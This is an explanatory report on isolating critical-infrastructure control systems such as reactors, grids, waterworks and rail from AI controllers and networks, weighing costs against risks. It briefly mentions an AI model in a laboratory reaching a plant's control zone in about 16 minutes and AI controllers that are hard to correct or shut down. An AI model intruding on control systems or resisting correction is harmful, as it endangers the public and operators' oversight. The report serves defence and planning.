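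A command can also harm a system other than the one it controls. If a remote AI runs 500 waterworks, each with a 200-kilowatt pump, and starts every pump in the same minute, it adds 100 MW of demand to the power grid. This could happen without anyone intending it, since a drop in the price of electricity could prompt the same decision at every site. CISA says unreliable AI in OT could raise the risk of cascading failure because actions would be more tightly coupled.

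Fixed shares are the simplest protection. If each of the three gates limits its pumps to 200 m³ an hour, the towns can't overdraw the source, and the gates don't need to communicate. But a town can't use the other towns' spare capacity when their tanks are full. For the power grid, each site could add its own random delay of up to 30 minutes before starting a pump, which would spread the 100 MW over half an hour.

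A central gate could share capacity among sites more efficiently, but it would need a link to every site, and an intruder who took over the gate could reach them all. Each site should therefore keep its own gate, and the central gate should be able to tighten local limits but never relax them. The local rule that refills a nearly empty tank should take priority over both gates.

A faulty model update can also cause the same error at all 500 waterworks on the same day. The supplier can limit the damage by updating a few sites first and waiting long enough for problems to appear. At an air-gapped plant, some of this delay happens anyway.

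## How do critical sectors isolate their control systems today?

American nuclear plants isolate their control systems more strictly than most civilian infrastructure does, although the binding rule doesn't mention air gaps or data diodes. In every sector, what owners install differs from what the law requires. Some owners do more than is required, while in other sectors the law requires very little.

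### Nuclear plants

The main American rule for nuclear plants is 10 CFR 73.54, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. It requires a plant to provide "high assurance" that its digital systems can withstand cyberattacks up to the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers a plant must be ready for. The rule covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and any supporting equipment whose compromise would affect them. The owner must identify all of this, protect it in several layers, and be able to detect, respond to and recover from attacks, but can choose which technology to use.

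The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (Regulatory Guide 5.71, 2010) describes a model plant with five security levels, as Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* notes. Level 4 holds the most critical systems and level 0 is the public world, the reverse of the Purdue model's numbering. Data may flow only outward from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, and a device at a lower level may not open a connection to a higher one. The corporate office can therefore see the reactor's coolant temperature but can't send anything back.

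These guides are not binding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide for newer designs, confirms that owners may use other methods that satisfy the regulations. But the commission must approve each plant's cybersecurity plan, which then becomes part of the plant's licence. An owner who committed to one-way hardware in the plan therefore can't simply replace it with a firewall, even though the guides are voluntary.

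One-way hardware is standard at American reactors. The industry agreed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on interim milestones, including installing a one-way device between levels 2 and 3 by the end of 2012. Inspectors checked these milestones and then, from 2017, verified that owners had fully implemented their programmes, according to the *NRC Inspection Manual*. Much of the safety equipment in older reactors is also analogue, so it has no program for an intruder to change.

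It is harder to say how well this has worked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) reports that no plant has ever filed a notification under the special rule for cyberattacks. Plants have instead used the general procedures for reporting safety and security events, so the lack of notifications doesn't mean there have been no incidents. The NRC now proposes to drop the special notifications.

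Isolated systems still need software updates and other files, which usually arrive on portable media that staff check first. The owner must also evaluate any modification to a protected system before making it. That requirement would be a serious obstacle for an AI that retrains every day, as the one in the Trane building tests did, because each new model would presumably count as a modification.

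Existing rules leave little room for an AI to run a large reactor. Only licensed operators may work the controls, and one must be present there whenever the reactor is running. Nuclear plants have so far used AI for support work. In November 2024, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use generative AI on local computers to search technical documents. The software can't move a control rod, though a wrong answer could mislead an engineer.

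The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) clearest isolation requirement applies to documents rather than reactors. Plants may currently use only standalone computers to store and process safeguards information, which includes sensitive details of their security. The June 2026 proposal would let staff view this information over a network from a protected central system. The NRC says that standalone computers have become a significant burden, especially for companies designing new reactors, and that cybersecurity has matured since it wrote the requirement.

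The same proposal would remove about 19% of the security controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71. The NRC wants the guide to focus on safety and security rather than general good practice, and would give plants credit for measures they already use. It is difficult to say whether this would weaken protection without knowing which controls an owner would stop using. The change would not by itself open a path for remote commands.

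### Reactors without operators on site

Some companies want to build microreactors that people can supervise from off-site. These reactors would produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and possible sites include remote communities and military bases. A village that needs one megawatt can't easily pay for a full control-room staff around the clock.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a set of rules, Part 57, for these reactors. The commission says applicants could include features that allow off-site or autonomous operation. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine.

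To qualify, a reactor would have to keep the dose at the site boundary within 1 rem in an accident, roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen. It could contain at most 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a law firm's summary, explains that the staffing rules then depend on whether the reactor needs operators to stay within that dose:

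- At an operator-dependent plant, people may have to act to keep the dose within the limit. The NRC would license each operator individually.
- At an operator-independent plant, the dose stays within the limit even if nobody does anything. Operators would work under a general licence that covers them as a class.

The general licence would be much less demanding. The owner would train and examine the operators under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversight, and they would not need a medical examination. A full-scale simulator of the control room would be optional. The NRC expects that operators at some of these plants may go very long periods without having to adjust the reactor's power by hand. They would then get little routine practice, so the owner would also have to run a programme to keep them proficient.

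A reactor that stays safe when nobody acts can tolerate a lost link, but it may not tolerate a harmful command. An intruder might withdraw control rods or switch off a pump. The designer would therefore have to show separately that no sequence of commands over the link could push the dose above the limit. If the physics of the core guarantees this, the reactor is safe from its remote controller, unlike the hypothetical water tank. If the guarantee depends on a computer that blocks bad commands, that computer needs the same protection as the gate at the tank.

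Part 57 would require a cybersecurity programme based on the consequences of an attack. A similar rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 73.110, already exists for Part 53, the NRC's framework for a wider range of new reactors. It requires "reasonable assurance" rather than "high assurance" and scales protection according to whether an attack could release radioactive material above set doses or cause physical security systems to fail. The June proposal would also let new applicants under the older licensing frameworks choose this rule instead of 73.54.

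Counting only these consequences is reasonable for a nuclear regulator, but it leaves out the loss of power to customers. If a microreactor were an Arctic village's only source of electricity and an intruder shut it down in January, people could freeze. The attack might still count as minor under this approach because no radiation escaped. The village would need a backup generator that doesn't depend on the reactor's link.

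Remote operation also conflicts with the architecture in Regulatory Guide 5.71. A remote operator would connect from a lower security level than the reactor's controls, and the guide's model blocks inward connections of that kind. An applicant would have to propose another design, perhaps with a data diode for readings and a separate, heavily restricted path for commands. The NRC has asked the public whether remote and autonomous operation need more requirements or guidance, which suggests it hasn't settled the details.

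The proposal licenses only people, not AIs. An autonomous controller would presumably be part of the plant's design, so the NRC would review it like other equipment. Its developers would have to explain how it behaves in conditions the designers did not foresee, which is much harder for a neural network than for a fixed shutdown rule.

An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final version of Part 57. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that early that October the NRC finalised a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, and called it "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" since the order. That description implies that Part 57 was still pending. The proposed version came out more than two months after its deadline, so the final one could be late too. Commissioner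 Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "very senior, most experienced folks" were leaving the agency, which may make it harder for the NRC to review an unfamiliar kind of controller.

### Electricity

A nuclear power station can be subject to two sets of cybersecurity rules. In 2010 the NRC decided that its rule also covered equipment outside the reactor that could affect radiological safety, such as parts of the turbine systems. The electricity regulator's rules had previously covered that equipment.

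The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. They apply to large power stations, transmission and control centres, but mostly not to the local lines that serve homes. Owners classify their systems as high, medium or low impact. They must keep the most important ones inside an electronic perimeter and state a reason for every connection they permit. Anyone who logs in to these systems remotely must go through an intermediate computer, with encryption and more than one form of identification.

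This is segmentation, and the standards don't require an air gap. For years they focused on traffic that crossed the perimeter, so an intruder who got inside could move around with little risk of detection. A newer standard, CIP-015, requires owners to monitor traffic inside the perimeter for unusual activity. The federal regulator approved it in June 2025. Owners must comply from October 2028 at control centres and from October 2030 at the other sites it covers.

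CIP-015 applies to high-impact systems, and to medium-impact ones only if outsiders can reach them over a network. Exempting a medium-impact substation with no such connection saves its owner money, but malware carried in on a memory stick could then go unnoticed for years, as several espionage programs that ESET studied did.

A grid operator can't simply disconnect, because its job is to balance supply and demand together with its neighbours. Every few seconds, a control centre calculates how far its area is out of balance. Leaving out a small correction for meter errors, the formula is

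ACE = (Xₐ − Xₛ) − 10·B·(Fₐ − Fₛ),

where ACE stands for area control error. Xₐ and Xₛ are the actual and scheduled exports in megawatts, and Fₐ and Fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequency in hertz. B is a negative number that reflects how strongly the area should respond to a change in frequency.

Suppose an area is scheduled to export 500 MW but is exporting 450 MW. The frequency is 59.98 Hz instead of 60 Hz, and the frequency bias, B, is −100 MW per 0.1 Hz. The export shortfall contributes −50 MW to the error and the low frequency contributes −20 MW. The total error is −70 MW, so the area's power stations have to produce 70 MW more.

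The control centre can measure the frequency locally, but it also needs readings from every line that crosses its border and a schedule agreed with its neighbours. Suppose exports on one line fall by another 100 MW but the reading from that line is stuck at its old value. If the frequency barely moves, the formula still gives −70 MW instead of −170 MW, and the neighbours have to cover the difference.

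The blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, showed how dangerous missing information can be. Alarm software had failed at an Ohio utility, so its operators did not realise how many lines they were losing. The regional coordinator could not warn them properly because its computer model was working from incomplete data. Cutting the links between control centres would make such gaps in information normal.

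Individual substations and power stations can be much more isolated than control centres. A protective relay measures the current in its own line and can open a breaker without an outside command. Planned isolation may also let part of a grid run alone for a while, but that part must balance its own supply and demand from the moment it separates.

NERC requires certified human operators for real-time control of the transmission system. Machine learning mostly helps them forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Operators use these forecasts to decide which power stations to start, so the forecasts still affect the grid. A wrong forecast is easier to catch than a wrong command because operators can compare it with actual demand hour by hour. They also keep some generation in reserve to cover errors.

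### Water

American water utilities have far fewer cybersecurity obligations than power companies. A 2018 federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their electronic control systems, and to review the assessment every five years. It doesn't require particular protections. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and industry groups sued.

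Most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, so even the risk assessment requirement doesn't apply to them. Braham, the Minnesota town whose treatment plant stopped in the July 2026 attack, has one of these systems.

Small utilities use remote access because they can't staff their plants around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, even before covering holidays and sick leave. A town like Braham may have one or two people for the whole system. With a remote connection, an operator can check a tank from home at three in the morning, and a contractor can fix a fault without driving for hours.

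For many of these tasks, the utility needs to receive readings but not send commands. A data diode could carry alarms out to the operator's phone, and the operator could drive to the plant. Whether this is fast enough depends on the process. The hypothetical tank takes at least two hours to reach either limit, so a 40-minute drive leaves plenty of time. A utility with ten distant sites and one operator would have more trouble, since a storm can set off several alarms at once.

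A small utility may also lack someone who can set up a diode and its proxies. A simple alarm dialler with no access to the controls might then be better, even though it gives the operator much less information.

No federal rule limits what an AI may do at a waterworks, and CISA's advice to keep a person involved and maintain a fallback is voluntary. Suppliers already sell software that uses AI to find leaks or schedule pumps. The water sector has the weakest rules, and many utilities would struggle to make up for them, because a utility that can't keep a firewall up to date is poorly placed to supervise an AI that changes setpoints.

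### Rail

Railways have an advantage over waterworks and power grids because a train can usually stop safely. For more than a century, signalling engineers have designed systems so that trains normally stop when a signal loses power or contact.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a modern example. In its radio-based version, a control centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel up to a certain point. The train's own computer works out when it has to brake to stop before that point. At speed v and deceleration a, the braking distance is

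d = v² / (2a).

A train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) that can slow by 0.7 m/s every second needs about 1,410 metres to stop. If it is authorised to travel another 3,000 metres when the radio fails, it can continue at full speed for about 36 seconds before it must brake, and it needs no further message to stop in time. Each country can set how long a train may go without a valid message and whether it then brakes immediately.

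The centre and the train check each radio message with secret keys that they share, so an intruder can't simply invent a longer authority. The arrangement is similar to the broker at the water tank, in that a small set of authenticated messages enters and a local computer enforces the limit. The railway has to distribute the keys and keep them secret for many years, which is a substantial job across several countries.

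In the United States, a similar system called positive train control has operated since the end of 2020 on all the lines where federal law requires it. It can brake a train that is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. Since 2022, federal security directives have required major railways to divide their networks so that trains can keep running safely if an intruder takes over the office computers.

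Stopping can cause its own problems, and an attacker can exploit them. In August 2023 someone broadcast an emergency stop signal over an old radio system in Poland and halted more than 20 trains. Nobody was hurt, and the system worked as designed. But it had no authentication, so the safety feature also let anyone with the right radio disrupt service easily. Stopping can also be dangerous in some places, such as a tunnel filling with smoke.

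Full automation doesn't require AI. Driverless metros have run for decades on conventional programs that engineers can analyse line by line. European software standards have also discouraged AI in the most critical functions. The 2011 edition of EN 50128, which covers railway control software, rated AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at every safety integrity level. Railways can use AI more freely for timetables and for spotting worn track, because a conventional signalling system still controls whether a train may move.

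### AI clouds without the internet

Defence and intelligence agencies want current AI models but can't send secret documents to an ordinary cloud, so cloud companies have built separate versions. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to American intelligence agencies in a cloud cut off from the internet. In August 2025 Google made its Gemini models generally available on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a set of hardware and software that runs in the customer's own building.

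In Google's documentation, "air-gapped" means that the system never has to connect to Google Cloud or the public internet, even for management. The customer, Google or another company can operate it. The operator's staff have much of the power that a remote administrator has in an ordinary cloud, so the owner has to decide whom to trust with that power.

An agency may connect thousands of computers at many sites to the cloud over its own classified network. These computers have no route to the internet, but they are not air-gapped from the cloud, so under the strict definition the gap surrounds the whole network of cloud and users. One infected laptop inside the gap could still attack the other computers, so the Pentagon's zero-trust requirements matter there too.

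Someone has to import new models and software updates as files and check them. Testing how a new model behaves on the agency's tasks takes far longer than transferring it. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-way link at 1 gigabit a second could deliver in about 19 minutes.

Microsoft described its 2024 model as static, meaning it could read an agency's files but did not learn from them. This prevents one user's secrets from reaching another through the model's weights, though not necessarily by other routes.

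These clouds show that a large language model can work without an outside connection. But they are poor evidence about control, because people mainly use them to analyse documents, write text and help programmers. An agency that used one to send setpoints to a distant plant would have a remote AI controller on a private network, and a harmful command could still reach the plant over a permitted route.

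### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, divides the work the other way round, with AI driving from inside the car and people helping remotely. In a confusing situation, the car can request advice from a remote worker, such as which lane is open. Waymo says the car doesn't rely only on the answer and remains in control throughout. California requires a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator, but the car can steer and brake without it.

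On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic, and some added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo published its explanation three days after the power cut. The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that Saturday. But they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

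This account comes from the company, which has an interest in presenting the problem as one of excessive caution. But it is specific about the cause, and even a modest excess of requests can soon create a backlog with long waits. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 2,400 an hour. If 3,000 arrive every hour, 600 are waiting after the first hour, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. After two hours, it takes half an hour.

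The same could happen to a control room that must approve an AI's commands. Approval requests that arrive at a manageable rate on normal days may arrive all at once during a storm, when operators are busiest. The plant therefore needs a safe way to continue while a request is unanswered, and its owner should test what happens when every site sends a request in the same minute.

Stopping was also a worse fallback for the taxis than it is for trains. A railway keeps other trains away from a stopped train, but a car stopped in a junction can block a fire engine. Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups.

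### How the sectors compare

In a driverless taxi, an AI directly controls a process in which a mistake can kill someone within seconds. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a comparable case in nuclear power, electricity transmission, drinking-water treatment or railway signalling. The closest industrial example is probably the Fadhili gas plant, which kept its existing safety functions when AI agents began controlling part of the process. Companies don't have to announce such projects, so there may be others.

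| Sector | What the rules require | What owners typically install | What may enter | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US reactors | Strong protection of safety and security systems; no specific technology | One-way hardware between the plant and its business network | Checked files and updates; no remote commands to the most critical systems | Supports staff, e.g. by searching documents |
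| Microreactors | Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in early October 2026 | Nothing yet under these rules | Remote commands, if the NRC approves the design | Could operate a plant autonomously, if the NRC approves |
| US electricity transmission | A controlled perimeter; internal monitoring from 2028 | Segmented networks linked to those of neighbours | Readings, schedules and instructions from other operators | Forecasts and advice |
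| US drinking water | A risk assessment for systems serving over 3,300 people | Varies widely; remote access is common at small utilities | Commands from staff and contractors | Mostly leak detection and pump scheduling |
| Rail | Automatic train protection on many main lines | Local braking computers with radio or trackside signals | Authenticated permission to move, on modern systems | Maintenance and timetables |
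| Air-gapped AI clouds | Government rules for classified information | Separate hardware with no route to the internet | Imported models, updates and users' data | Analysis, writing and programming |
| Driverless taxis in California | State permits and a link to a remote operator | An AI in the car and people who advise it | Advice, maps and software updates | Drives the car |

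## When is isolation worth its cost?

Isolation is worth its cost when the damage it prevents in an average year exceeds what the owner pays for it per year. The owner can estimate that cost fairly well, but not the damage prevented. Many owners also have a cheaper option, planned isolation, which means preparing to disconnect a normally connected plant and keep it running.

### What isolation costs

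Labour is the most visible cost. Hammer writes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that remote connections save site visits and let a crew of two run a plant that used to need six. A plant that cuts its connections has to refill some of those jobs. Someone must also carry in updates and test them, and the owner can no longer send security data to an outside company that watches for intruders. Any energy savings from a remote AI also end. The table adds up these costs for an imaginary waterworks, using invented figures.

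| Extra cost of isolation | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Two more staff for night cover and site visits | 180,000 |
| Carrying in and testing updates | 90,000 |
| Security monitoring on site | 80,000 |
| Energy that the AI would have saved | 150,000 |
| Total | 500,000 |

Isolation also makes a plant easier to damage in some ways, because patches arrive late or never. A speaker quoted by AFCEA, an American association for defence communications, said that faith in air gaps had led people to stop patching and modernising, and that some systems still run 50-year-old applications. Outside help reaches an isolated plant more slowly too. S&P Global reports that a US executive order of June 2026 set up a central channel through which infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies can get flaws patched before attackers use them. Staff at an isolated plant can hear the same warning by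 telephone, but someone still has to bring the patch to the site.

An air-gapped AI controller is also slower to correct or shut down, because its supplier can't reach it remotely. Wam Voster, an analyst at the research company Gartner, predicts in Computertrends' *Chybující AI?* that a misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The prediction is weak evidence, but his advice to give authorised operators an override is sensible, especially at an isolated plant.

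### What connection costs

Every connection gives attackers a possible way in, and suppliers control many of these connections. In January 2024 attackers guessed the password to a control screen that a supplier ran for the town of Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, as Hammer recounts. A connected plant also depends on its suppliers staying in business and keeping their services running.

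Connection lets one fault reach many sites at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled Windows computers around the world. *America's hidden national security vulnerability* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that Delta Air Lines estimated its own loss at about $500 million, although nobody had attacked it. Late patching occasionally helps, because a plant that carried in its updates a week late would have known not to install that one.

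### A decision rule

Let p₁ be the yearly chance of a serious intrusion at a connected plant, p₂ the chance if the same plant is isolated, L the loss from such an intrusion and C the yearly cost of isolation. The owner should isolate the plant if

(p₁ − p₂) × L > C.

Suppose the waterworks would lose $50 million and isolation costs $0.5 million a year. Isolation is worth its cost if it lowers the annual chance of that loss by more than C / L = 0.5 / 50, or 1 percentage point. Lowering the chance from 3% to 1.5% prevents an average loss of $0.75 million a year, which is more than isolation costs. Lowering it from 1.2% to 0.6% prevents only $0.3 million a year, which is less. Isolation halves the risk in both cases, so a supplier's claim that a product halves the risk isn't enough to show that it's worth buying.

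The rule accounts for isolation's non-financial drawbacks through p₂. If old software and careless use of memory sticks raise the isolated plant's chance from 1.5% to 2.2%, isolation reduces the chance by only 0.8 percentage points and is no longer worth its cost.

The owner should also compare isolation with the best alternative, not just with a PLC left open to the internet. Suppose a well-run gateway costs $60,000 a year and lowers the chance from 3% to 2%. It prevents $0.5 million in losses, for a net gain of $440,000. The air gap prevents $0.75 million in losses but has a net gain of only $250,000, so the gateway is the better purchase even though it gives less protection.

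### Faster attackers, many sites and harm to outsiders

AI could raise the chance of an intrusion. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. At the waterworks, isolation lowers the chance from 1.2% to 0.6%. If faster attackers triple the chance without isolation to 3.6% but leave the chance with isolation at 0.6%, isolation prevents $1.5 million in expected losses a year, three times its cost, instead of $0.3 million.

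But the same letter points out that AI gives defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses, and connected plants receive those fixes first. If the connected plant's chance rises only to 1.8% while the isolated plant's doubles to 1.2% because it is still waiting for patches, the difference stays at 0.6 points. Micah Steffenson, who manages research on sabotage at Idaho National Laboratory, thinks owners can't get ahead by patching and argues for redesigning the most critical functions. A hardwired float switch is a small example, since it works the same however many software flaws an AI finds.

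An attack on many plants at once raises the average loss per plant. Suppose the $50 million comes from an outage that costs $5 million a day and takes a repair team 10 days to fix. If 30 plants fail together and the region has five teams, the first five plants recover after 10 days and the last five after 60. The average outage lasts 35 days and costs $175 million. The Australian Signals Directorate expects competition for suppliers, fuel, chemicals and incident responders in a crisis.

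Much of the harm may also fall on people other than the owner. If residents, hospitals and businesses lose another $150 million from the original ten-day outage, the full loss is $200 million.

| Loss that the rule counts | Dollars | Reduction at which isolation pays |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's loss when one plant fails | 50 million | 1 point a year |
| The owner's loss when 30 plants fail together | 175 million | 0.29 points |
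| One plant's failure, including harm to outsiders | 200 million | 0.25 points |

The middle row would apply in full only if every serious intrusion were part of a regional wave. If one in ten were, the average loss would be $62.5 million and the threshold would be 0.8 points.

The last row is the best economic argument for regulation. Isolation costs the owner $0.5 million. Reducing the chance by 0.6 percentage points saves the owner only $0.3 million, so it will sensibly stay connected, even though isolation would have saved everyone together $1.2 million. A government can change this by requiring isolation or by helping to pay for it. Helping to pay may be the only realistic choice for a small town's waterworks.

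### Why the probabilities are poorly known

Nobody can look up p₁ and p₂. According to Hammer, hackers have never caused a blackout of the American grid, seized control of a gas pipeline there or made anyone's tap water unsafe. This is reassuring, but a record with no events is weak evidence about small probabilities. If the yearly chance of an event were 14%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going 20 years without one.

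Measuring a difference of 1 percentage point is harder still. Suppose researchers followed 100 connected plants, each with a true intrusion risk of 2% a year, and 100 isolated plants, each with a true risk of 1%. After ten years they would expect 20 intrusions in the first group and 10 in the second, and luck could easily account for much of that gap. Attackers would also have changed their methods in that time.

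An owner can work out the threshold first and then ask whether the reduction is likely to exceed it. Suppose the owner's advisers estimate the reduction at 0.3 to 3 points. If the threshold is 0.25 points, every estimate exceeds it, and the owner should isolate even though the advisers disagree. If the threshold is 1 point, the estimates fall on both sides of it, and a cheap, reversible measure is more attractive than a permanent air gap.

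### CI Fortify and planned isolation

Governments have recently begun to promote such a measure under the name CI (critical infrastructure) Fortify. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) asked operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. It also asked them to be able to rebuild those systems completely.

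CISA launched an American programme with the same name in May 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, the agency tells operators to plan for a crisis in which they can't trust telecommunications, the internet or their suppliers, and attackers already have a foothold in the control network. Operators should first find out how much service their most critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases, need, and then prepare to supply it in isolation for weeks or months.

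Joint advice from the two agencies and their partners followed on 28 July 2026. It distinguishes separation from isolation (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). A control network is physically separate if it shares no active equipment, such as switches or servers, with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the network and keep operating. Owners need to build the separation first, because if the office and the plant share a switch, turning it off for one turns it off for the other.

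The advice also covers "enabling systems", such as backup power, cooling and physical security, which don't control the process but which the plant can't run without. It says operators should manage these systems from the critical network. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), from WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, draws attention to hidden dependencies on office computers for logins, network addresses, time and backups. After a disconnection, the pumps might keep running while the operators can't log in to their screens.

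For a fictitious electricity transmission company, the agencies sketch five steps:

1. Block access to the control network by staff working remotely.
2. Block remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between the control network and other kinds of network.
4. Cut the less important links to other control networks.
5. Isolate the control network and vital systems completely.

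The company agrees in advance what will trigger each step. An AI controller in an office network or the cloud would lose its link by step 3, while the company could keep exchanging essential data with neighbouring grids until step 5. The plant would therefore have to run without its AI quite early in a crisis.

The agencies recommend periodic tests that isolate all vital systems together, because testing one system can miss dependencies among the others. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan. ProcessOnline's *Critical industries need to know how to isolate, rather than ignore* argues that nobody can improvise isolation during an incident, because the owner must already know which systems are vital.

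Full physical isolation isn't feasible everywhere. A utility with distant pumping stations may have to use a telephone company's lines, in which case the advice is to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device. CISA (2026) nevertheless calls physical isolation "the most risk-effective solution". Its announcement gives no figures, and whether the claim holds for a particular plant depends on the costs in the decision rule.

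### How an office computer stopped a pipeline

In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. They hit the company's office systems with ransomware, a program that locks data until the victim pays. The company shut down all 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week, according to the Australian agency's 2025 guidance.

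Colonial had a reason for the precaution. Hammer notes that in February 2020 ransomware had spread from another gas company's office network into its control network and encrypted operators' screens, though it did not affect the PLCs. Press reports in 2021 also suggested that Colonial's billing system was affected, and a company that can't record how much fuel each customer received may stop deliveries even if every pump works.

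A data diode between the pipeline and the office would have kept the ransomware out of the controls, but the company still would have been unable to bill its customers. An owner who wants to keep operating through such an attack has to list the business tasks that delivery depends on and find a local substitute for each. For billing, meters could store three months of readings on site so that the company can charge its customers later.

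### Three months without the AI

Most respondents in the SANS survey doubted they could fully sustain manual operation for 48 hours, and three months is 45 times as long. An AI-run plant therefore needs conventional automation to do most of the work, with people supervising it.

Three months is also long enough for the season to change. If the hypothetical water tank loses its AI in spring, pump speed 6 matches the town's demand of 100 m³ an hour. By summer the town may use 180 m³ an hour, and at speed 6 the tank would fall from 600 m³ to its low limit of 200 m³ in five hours. The PLC's rule of starting the pumps at 400 m³ and stopping them at 700 m³ still works, because at full speed the pumps add 250 m³ an hour.

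The rule works less well on a very hot evening. If demand reaches 300 m³ an hour for four hours, the tank loses 200 m³ even with the pumps at full speed. An AI would have forecast the demand and filled the tank beforehand. The rule may let the volume drop to 400 m³ just as demand peaks, leaving the tank at its low limit with no reserve by the end of the evening. Someone at the plant has to know this and raise the two levels in June, perhaps to 600 and 850 m³.

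The AI may also do jobs that nobody thinks of as control. It might filter false alarms, decide when a bearing needs replacing or tell staff when to order chlorine. Some programs stop working if they can't check their licence over the internet. The simplest way to find such dependencies is to switch the AI off for a week in each season and see what staff find they need. This also lets operators practise running the plant themselves.

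A plant whose AI runs on site could keep using it through the three months, though without corrections from the supplier. Updates would have to come in on memory sticks, and the computers that scan those sticks may also stop receiving updates, according to the joint advice. The owner should still be able to turn the AI off. When the link comes back, the plant will have missed three months of patches, so it makes sense to install them before restoring other connections. A remote AI should only give advice at first, since the plant may have changed while it was disconnected.

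### Disconnecting before the intruder reaches the controls

Planned isolation prevents an intrusion only if the plant disconnects in time. With the figures used above, a permanent air gap that lowers the chance of an intrusion from 3% to 1.5% has a net gain of $250,000 a year. Suppose planned isolation costs $150,000 a year and prevents a share q of the intrusions that the air gap would prevent. Its net gain is q × $750,000 − $150,000, which exceeds $250,000 only if q is above 53%, so the plant would have to disconnect in time in slightly more than half of those cases.

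Whether staff can isolate a system before an intruder reaches its controls depends on who may disconnect it. Suppose an alarm sounds 5 minutes after an intrusion starts, staff need 20 minutes to reach a manager who can approve the disconnection, and the work takes another 10. The response takes 35 minutes in total, while one AI model in Booz Allen's laboratory needed just over 16 minutes to reach the control zone. If the operator on duty may disconnect the system with a single switch, without asking for approval, the response could take 8 minutes.

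Such an operator will sometimes disconnect unnecessarily, but a false alarm costs little if the plant keeps running. In the invented budget, extra staff and lost energy savings come to about $900 a day. False alarms cost far more if disconnecting stops production. Benjamin Bachmann, head of information security at the industrial services company Bilfinger, warns in Help Net Security's *The air gap is a myth and other OT security truths* (2026) that an attacker can then stop production just by triggering the owner's isolation plan. He calls that "a free denial-of-service button". Bilfinger's engineers and security staff agree in advance which zone to isolate, under which conditions and at what hourly cost.

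Disconnecting a network in a crisis, however quickly, cannot keep out an intruder who is already inside. American agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, argues that isolation is not enough without controls inside the plant, because attackers often move through trusted connections and stolen logins well before anyone responds to a crisis. He sells such controls, but CISA also assumes in its worst-case scenario that attackers are inside before the response begins.

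Disconnecting still helps at this stage, because the intruder can no longer send new commands or see what the plant is doing. Malware left inside has to rely on the instructions it already carries, which may include one to act when the link goes down. The owner then needs the second half of CI Fortify, the ability to rebuild. This requires tested offline copies of firmware and settings, and spare equipment near the sites that would need it. A copy made during those five years could contain the intruder's changes, so the owner should keep older copies too.

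### Taking life-critical systems off public networks

Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, wants some systems to stay permanently disconnected. According to Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, a Czech report on his keynote speech, these include grid control, water and sewage works, air traffic control, emergency dispatch, national payments and the command of weapons. Everything else would stay online. Nothing could enter the critical systems from outside, data could leave only through a data diode, and critical sites would communicate over private lines. He would also ban AI inside the isolated networks, because an air gap doesn't protect against a system the owner has installed there.

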